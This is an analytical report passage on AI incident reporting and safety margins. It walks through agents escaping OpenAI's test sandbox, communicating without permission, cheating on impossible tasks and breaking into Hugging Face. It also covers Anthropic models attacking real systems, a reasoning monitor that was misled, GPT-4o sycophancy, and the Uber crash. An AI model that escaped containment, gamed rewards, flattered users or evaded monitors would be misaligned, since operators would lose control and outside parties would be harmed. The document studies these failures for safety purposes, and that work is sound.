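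Gomez and colleagues call continuing harm of this kind a "standing condition". Unlike a latent condition, it is already hurting people, but it has no clear beginning or end. A rule triggered by any harm would always be active, and one that requires a distinct event might never apply. They suggest adopting the approach of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the signal to escalate would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

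This could detect gradual deterioration, provided the baseline stays fixed. Suppose a company must report any rise of more than 10% over the previous year, and harm grows by 9% a year. Harm would nearly double in eight years without a report, because each year's level becomes the baseline for the next, as each safe shuttle flight did at NASA. Gomez and colleagues add that a reliable baseline would need agreed categories of harm and much more data, probably from several developers.

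### When must a company report?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require some developers to report incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three laws' definitions, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's reporting deadline.

| Law | Main triggers | Can a report be due before any harm? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
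| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Generally no, with a partial exception for rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Yes, for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
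| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as California's | Yes, for deception | 72 hours |

The deception clause is the closest of these triggers to near-miss reporting. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But it applies only if the developer judges that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke such deception. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) writes that US lawmakers have yet to solve the problem of serious failures in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

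PocketOS's loss would not have met the American definitions, since the agent did not injure anyone or deceive a developer. It could have met the European definition if it counted as serious harm to property. No law in the table would have required anyone to report the over-powerful token before the loss.

Narrow triggers make sense because a duty to report every excessive permission would overwhelm regulators with paperwork, and companies might stop looking for weaknesses they would have to disclose. Confidential reporting could cover those cases without a legal penalty. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of the current laws requires the reports to be published, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

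Gomez and colleagues make a strong case for compulsory reporting of the most dangerous events. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may see the theft without learning what the thief does next, and the police may see the later harm without knowing its source. If reporting waits for confirmed harm, neither has enough information to act. Public-health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

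### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two anonymously from companies. Many caused little or no harm, so the collection includes events that a news-based database would probably miss.

METR grades how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to conceal this. Each scale has four grades, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from a check that it stayed within its task to an active human investigation. These grades come close to recording how much safety margin remained, as nuclear regulators do when they estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor core. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could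 have fooled a user even on closer review. In none of the 25 did the agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if anyone had applied it.

The total of 44 cases is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI, so a company that disclosed nothing would look safer than one that disclosed a lot. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Repeating the collection with the same tests and grading could show whether agents need stronger oversight over time.

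In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would run the models themselves, interview staff and read complete transcripts. They would also search the training data for similar behaviour and investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced it.

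That search could reveal a weakness building up months before its trigger, which no public database can do. It would also be slow, since METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's own investigation at OpenAI took six days, according to a text reposted by beSpacific (2026), and did not cover the earlier incidents from training.

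## What led up to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents taking the test got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The training incidents that METR's six-day investigation did not cover had begun two months before the break-in.

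Most of the chronology comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI dated the break-in and several earlier warnings, so readers can work out how long people had to act on each warning.

### The warnings

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service, asking other agents for a file it needed for its task. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. The table lists what people at OpenAI then saw and did.

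| Date | Signal | Response | Days until the intrusion began (11 July) | Days until containment (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | None on record | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 | 23 |
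| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service | They take it offline, repair it and restrict access; tests resume on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data | Already over | 4 |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | Already over | 1 |

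The May date is approximate, and the containment date is slightly arbitrary. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, took wider measures on the 20th, and was still shutting down a leftover version of the main model on the 29th.

The time left before the intrusion matters more for prevention, because that is how long OpenAI had before anyone outside was harmed. On 27 June it had two weeks left, and its responders already knew which test was causing the activity. Once they decided to stop the tests in July, they needed only hours. But stopping the June run would not have been enough unless something else had changed before the next one. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, then restarted the tests two days later with the same model and the same kind of task.

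OpenAI had plenty of early signals but missed the intrusion itself. It learned about a week after the attack that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. It already suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not yet know whose, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

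The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators connected the two the next day, when they found that credentials they had recovered matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover the connection, though Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

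The agents acted faster than even the quickest response in the table. Between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### What made the system easy to tip over

Many research workloads used the same credential for the internal service by design, so agents that OpenAI regarded as separate could leave files where others would find them. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads after the outage, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. The credential was therefore only one part of the weakness.

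The test also contained tasks that agents could not complete as set. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. An unsolved task may still have a solution, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents who looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

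Similar tasks had caused trouble in training. The agent that left the note on 12 May needed a file it had no permitted way to reach. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it struggles to ensure that every problem has an intended solution when training on this scale.

The model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and the unintended route to the internet were open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, reports that when the company reviewed one of the training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to their task. Some earned rewards for this, which makes a model more likely to do it again.

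The overall rate of unauthorised messages from agents stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of serious ones, such as those sharing data between agents, rose sharply. A count of all unauthorised messages would not have shown this increase. The shuttle engineers saw the opposite pattern in the field joints, where damage became more frequent but not deeper.

OpenAI made these measurements only after the incident, but they are direct evidence of accumulated fragility because they measure the same behaviour repeatedly as it changed. Most case histories lack such evidence. The finding also helps explain why the July repair did not last. Rebuilding the service wiped the messages but could not undo anything the model had learned while the board was open.

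Finally, what some staff knew about the message board had not reached the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. They were repairing a compromised service without knowing that agents had been using it to cooperate for nearly two months.

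OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in this test.

### Which event was the trigger?

METR traces the attack to a message on 8 July from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board this agent started, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. An investigator could equally trace the attack to the moment agents regained internet access, or to the discovery on 10 July of working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online.

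The choice makes little practical difference, because other agents were ready to do the same thing. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, though fewer agents used it. METR also reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board when stuck, and that agents act independently. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

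1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Once a board exists, agents that would never have started one can join it. A developer who tested a few hundred agents separately would probably see none of this.

### Could a test have found the problem?

The incident happened during a test that measured whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would stay within their task. The agents were answering ordinary test questions, and no attacker had given them a malicious input. A search for specific harmful inputs would therefore probably have missed the problem unless it combined an impossible task, a long time limit, a shared service and other agents.

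Two narrower tests would have been easier. Engineers could have checked, without using an AI model, whether one supposedly isolated workload could leave a file for another. They could also have given a single agent an unsolvable task and recorded whether it stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for stopping and reporting in such cases.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the hacking exercise. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Even after a reduction that large, some agents could still attack, because OpenAI runs so many. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, or perhaps fewer, since agents might have been less likely to join with fewer others on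 the board. But a single agent had found the credentials that it then shared with the rest. OpenAI also built the test after investigators knew what to look for.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the software had unknown flaws and models have become better at finding them. The internal service was another company's product, and the agents exploited flaws that its developer did not know about, so defenders could not have fixed them in advance. OpenAI argues that its controls suited the threat as understood at the time, but need to be stronger now that models are more capable. On this account, the safety margin shrank because the models improved while the isolation around them stayed much the same, just as Railway's API became riskier when agents began to use it.

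The unknown flaw explains how the agents got out better than it explains why OpenAI was unprepared. OpenAI had some warning, because its staff had seen agents on the internet without permission in May.

OpenAI identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with hopeless tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The agents' ability does not explain why they attacked anyone, since a capable agent could have reported that its task was impossible. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

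Their motive was also stranger than early reports suggested. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

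Under the misalignment explanation, it is hard to tell how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in its situation. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, long persistence and influence from other agents all at once. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. That figure suggests the model was at fault only if fewer than 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched ran on it, and nobody has published that share.

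The third explanation is organisational. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that blaming "rogue" agents obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they worked in. Each team saw a different problem. A researcher reading a transcript would notice strange model behaviour, a security tool would register suspicious network traffic, and an engineer would find a broken service. Singh thinks that repairing the service then became reason enough to continue, without anyone asking what the earlier failures meant for the test as a whole. He compares this with the normalization of deviance at NASA.

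*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives some independent support for this view. It reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The executives told them that tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time.

OpenAI's claim about monitoring also supports Singh. The company says that if its current monitoring of models' written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But staff already had six days' notice from the July outage, two weeks from the June alert and more than six weeks from the May observation. Another alert would have helped only if people had responded to it differently than they did to these earlier warnings.

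The comparison with NASA is imperfect, however. It could fit the decision on 27 June, because responders knew about the message board and let the run continue. It fits the decision to restart on 7 July less well, because the leaders in charge apparently did not understand what the agents had been doing. That looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy. The two problems need different remedies, because passing on information would help leaders who lack it but would do little for staff who have it and think it unimportant.

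The June alert may also have been hard to interpret, because responders saw signs of hacking during a test that asked agents to hack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff thought the activity was harmless, expected or too disruptive to stop.

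OpenAI has since decided that responders to the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued unless someone had a reason to stop it. Singh would go further and require a safety team to approve every restart and record its reasons.

### If one vulnerability had been missing

Suppose the agents had never found the flaw that put them back on the internet in July. If that flaw was the real cause, Hugging Face would have been safe. The other explanations predict something less comforting:

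- **Rising capability.** The agents would have found another flaw, and the delay would have depended on how many remained.
- **Misaligned behaviour.** They would have gone on cheating with whatever they could reach, possibly doing all the damage inside OpenAI.
- **Organisational conditions.** Further alerts would have arrived, staff would have handled them in the same way, and the tests would have continued until some route out appeared.

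Something close to this experiment took place when OpenAI blocked a known vulnerability and brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

That largely rules out a single unlucky flaw as the explanation. When there are several flaws, fixing one may achieve little. If agents have an independent 50% chance of finding each of five usable flaws during a test, they find at least one 97% of the time. Fixing one of the five lowers that figure to 94%. If there had been only one flaw, fixing it would have lowered the figure from 50% to zero.

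All three of the other explanations predict the quick return, so it does not show which is right. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one condition at a time, for example by giving the same model only solvable tasks or by putting a less persistent model in the same environment. The Decoder reports that METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes. If a version of the model trained without the May and June episodes did not set up message boards, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to do so from the open channel.

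To test the organisational explanation, OpenAI could mix the June alert with harmless ones from similar tests, remove the dates, and see whether responders from other teams would stop the run. It could then repeat the exercise with the May observation attached. If many more responders stopped the run, poor communication between teams was probably a large part of the problem.

The explanations can all be partly true. The agents needed a flaw, a reason to use it and enough time, and OpenAI's decisions gave them the time. OpenAI had more direct control over those decisions than over the other two factors, and it could have changed them without knowing about any vulnerability. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins during their own tests, so conditions specific to OpenAI probably don't fully explain the incident.

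### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, the company wrote "should have", which makes the stronger claim that somebody ought to have acted on the information, not just that it was available.

OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received and rightly dismissed, and the second claim can't be judged without that number. If staff received 200 such alerts in June and only one mattered, stopping for every alert would have interrupted the tests about seven times a day. Letting the run continue looks much harder to defend if they received only two.

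The outside investigation cannot fill this gap. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR's team read dated from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, lists what else was out of scope: how well safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were effective. The decision to let the run continue after the 27 June alert was also out of scope, even though the alert fell within the agreed dates. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Evidence for the organisational explanation therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question.

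Other limits affected what the investigators could say about the agents. Jackson and Ford report that they had no access to the main model and received fuller data only late in their work. They relied heavily on AI models, including one involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it, but admits that it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that companies might be discouraged from inviting investigators in future. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how clearly the agents were told to stay within the test.

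Some of the missing evidence may still come out. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could include any messages staff sent one another on 27 June.

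## What do other deployment failures show?

OpenAI could measure how its agents' behaviour changed over the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Few failures leave such a record, so that case may make accumulated fragility look more typical than it is. Several other failures have detailed first-hand accounts, and some of these failures look like ordinary defects.

### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

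In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when a code change exposed a dormant bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip.

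The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The traffic change triggered the worst problems, and the routing fault was a latent condition that had done little visible harm for three weeks. But the share of bad requests jumped when engineers made a change, and quality recovered once they had fixed the faults, so the safety margin did not wear away gradually.

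Anthropic deployed its first fix on 2 September, four weeks after the oldest fault began. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes. The faults affected different models and produced different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to any single cause.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This resilience helped to hide the faults. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

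Faults that affect a small share of traffic are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a healthy server answers 80% of test questions correctly and a faulty one answers 30%. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall score falls by 0.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, testers would need about 160,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. If 16% of requests go to faulty servers, the score falls by eight points, and about 440 answers from each period would be enough. Either test would have to send its questions through the same servers as customers' requests.

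Something similar happened again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding product worse in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March, engineers reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. They reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, they tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had chosen to do things. They fixed the bug on 10 April.
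- On 16 April, they told the model to be brief. They withdrew the instruction four days later, after a broader set of evaluations included one that showed a 3% drop.

The problems again overlapped, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced them at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Some staff were using a different build from the one customers had, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions.

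The two episodes had different technical causes, so the second was not a continuation of the first. Both revealed a weakness in detection, because users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Two episodes are too few to show whether that weakness was growing. Anthropic was also changing its products quickly, and more changes would produce more faults even if its tests stayed equally good.

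### When good changes combine badly

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI called this behaviour "sycophancy" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

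OpenAI trains such models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

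Suppose, for example, that training gives an honest answer a 1-point lead over a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.6, and any two leave 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. An engineer who tested each change separately would see the honest answer score higher every time. The effects of real changes may not be additive, and OpenAI has not published figures showing how much each change contributed.

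OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

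The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. It measured whether people approved of the model's answers, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will also do well in the trial. The testers' opinions mattered more because they did not depend on user approval.

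OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of testers' doubts even when the metrics look good. The rule's usefulness depends on how often testers have similar doubts about harmless updates. If they object to nearly every release, managers will probably start to discount their objections.

This case gives only limited support to the accumulation account. Several small changes together removed the safety margin, but they arrived in one update, and restoring the previous version largely solved the problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year. Sycophancy scores for each update could show whether the margin favoring honest answers over sycophantic ones had already been shrinking.

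The use of ChatGPT had changed more gradually. OpenAI writes that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. The same degree of flattery could therefore do more harm in 2025 than in 2024.

The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. Searching for malicious inputs would not have helped much, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. A small set of questions that invite flattery would probably have caught the problem.

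### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings 20 months later. The car's software is no longer in use, but few AI failures have had such a thorough independent investigation.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names one probable cause. The car's human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, failed to do so because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB lists these contributing factors separately:

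- Uber's unit did not assess safety risks adequately, supervise its operators effectively or do enough about their tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributes all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

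Herzberg's crossing is closer to a trigger than the probable cause is, because the operator was one of the defences and had been looking away for long periods before Herzberg reached the road. The NTSB calls such distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it is typical, replacing this operator with another would have left much of the risk in place.

The other defences were weak too. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed that delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and the software did not warn the operator when the delay began. Volvo, the car's manufacturer,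 had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving.

Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one in September and October 2017, which let it run more cars. This is the clearest evidence of a shrinking safety margin, because a protection existed and was removed less than six months before the crash. The second person had spent much of the time recording events on a laptop, so removing them took away less protection than removing a full-time lookout would have. By contrast, the disabled brakes and flawed software may have been part of the test programme from the start.

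Uber had some warning that operators were breaking its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from inside the cars and identified 18 who had done so, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained nine. But it kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate what share of the operators it checked had broken the ban. Even that share would have overstated phone use among operators in general, because Uber said it usually reviewed videos only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

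A test could probably have exposed the software's weakness. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they routinely encountered such people. Engineers could have put the same dummies in front of a car in automated mode. After the crash, Uber simulated the event with newer software and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the actual impact.

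That fix would not have helped with the next object the software misjudged. The NTSB accepts that an experimental system will have limitations, but argues that how dangerous they are depends on the safeguards around it. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The NTSB has good evidence that a series of actions and decisions led to the collision, but it did not measure whether the risk per mile had risen.

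### A misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

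The models were doing hacking exercises set up by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic told the models that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found no other cases as serious.

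In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that they believed their targets were simulated. By September, the company had re-run the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. It revised its view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but wrote that the error had "exposed a second failure".

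An unreleased research model, the newest of those involved, had stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. This became less reassuring when Anthropic re-ran that moment and the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

The open connection was a plain defect, and Anthropic has reported no sign that it got worse. The case for a longer build-up concerns the models' training. Anthropic trains models on many practice tasks, and tasks that can be completed only by cheating may teach a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. Some reviewers had also dismissed automated warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

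This decline in a safeguard is documented, but its link to the incidents is a hypothesis. To test it, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks. In simulations, that model attacked other systems much more readily than the company's released models did. The experiment shows that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents. Anthropic says that faulty tasks were not the only cause.

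The pattern is less clear across successive models. Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran its models in them. The table lists some of the results, with the models in the order Anthropic presents them.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
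| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Taken alone, the first four rows of the hacking results suggest that fragility was growing quickly, but the other measure was falling over the same models until Mythos 5 reversed the trend. Biased reasoning, which Anthropic measured separately, was also lower in its newest models than in older ones. These results suggest that Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model, rather than that models were steadily getting worse. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rankings, partly because the program that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour.

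A single decision may explain part of the difference. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised accepting that some tasks were impossible. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range of variation the company had seen before, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake. As with GPT-4o, clear evidence that people preferred the product outweighed a weak warning. The decision cannot explain the incidents involving other models.

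Checking the network connection before each exercise would have prevented all the incidents. The models' part in the failure would have been harder to find, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. One of its monitoring systems would also probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it.

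Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview its staff and examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could help METR judge whether the training backlog mattered.

### Do models get worse with age?

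Older research measured how often a model's performance declines just because time passes. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of predictive model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Performance declined in 91% of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases, the errors became more variable before the average error changed much.

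This is evidence that accumulated fragility is common in one kind of system. But Vela and colleagues simulated ageing with historical data instead of following deployed models, and a decline in accuracy is not necessarily a harmful failure. Their figure also predates wide use of chatbots, so it cannot be applied to chatbots directly.

The Claude faults are more recent and point to a different process. Performance fell within days or weeks because engineers had changed the software around the models, and it recovered when they reversed or repaired those changes, so the models' age had little to do with it. A language model that nobody retrains can still become outdated, but on a service that changes every few days, the effect of age would be hard to separate from that of the changes. To separate them, researchers would need to put the same questions to many services for months and know the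 date of every update.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What was the trigger? | Which conditions preceded it? | Which signals were visible? | Would a test for specific inputs have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | A routine change to traffic | A routing fault and a dormant compiler bug | Users' complaints | Only with enough questions sent through the faulty servers |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Three product changes | Staff and customers used different builds | Users' complaints from early March | Partly; a broader evaluation exposed one change |
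| GPT-4o, 2025 | The release of a combined update | No launch test for sycophancy; user approval both trained and judged the model | Expert testers' unease | Yes, with ordinary questions that invite flattery |
| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Disabled brakes, one operator instead of two, weak supervision | 18 operators caught using phones; frequent jaywalkers | Yes for the software, no for the supervision |
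| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | A model finding an open internet connection | Reliance on one layer of defence; a tendency to take reckless actions | Milder behaviour in earlier models; faulty training tasks | A connection check would have prevented the incidents; the models' behaviour needed an unusual scenario |

Every case had latent conditions, but the evidence that safety margin shrank over time is much weaker. The Tempe case includes one dated loss of protection. Anthropic's training backlog is another, though nobody has established that it contributed to the incidents. The Claude faults look like defects that engineers introduced and then repaired. The GPT-4o update falls somewhere between that kind of defect and a loss of margin over time.

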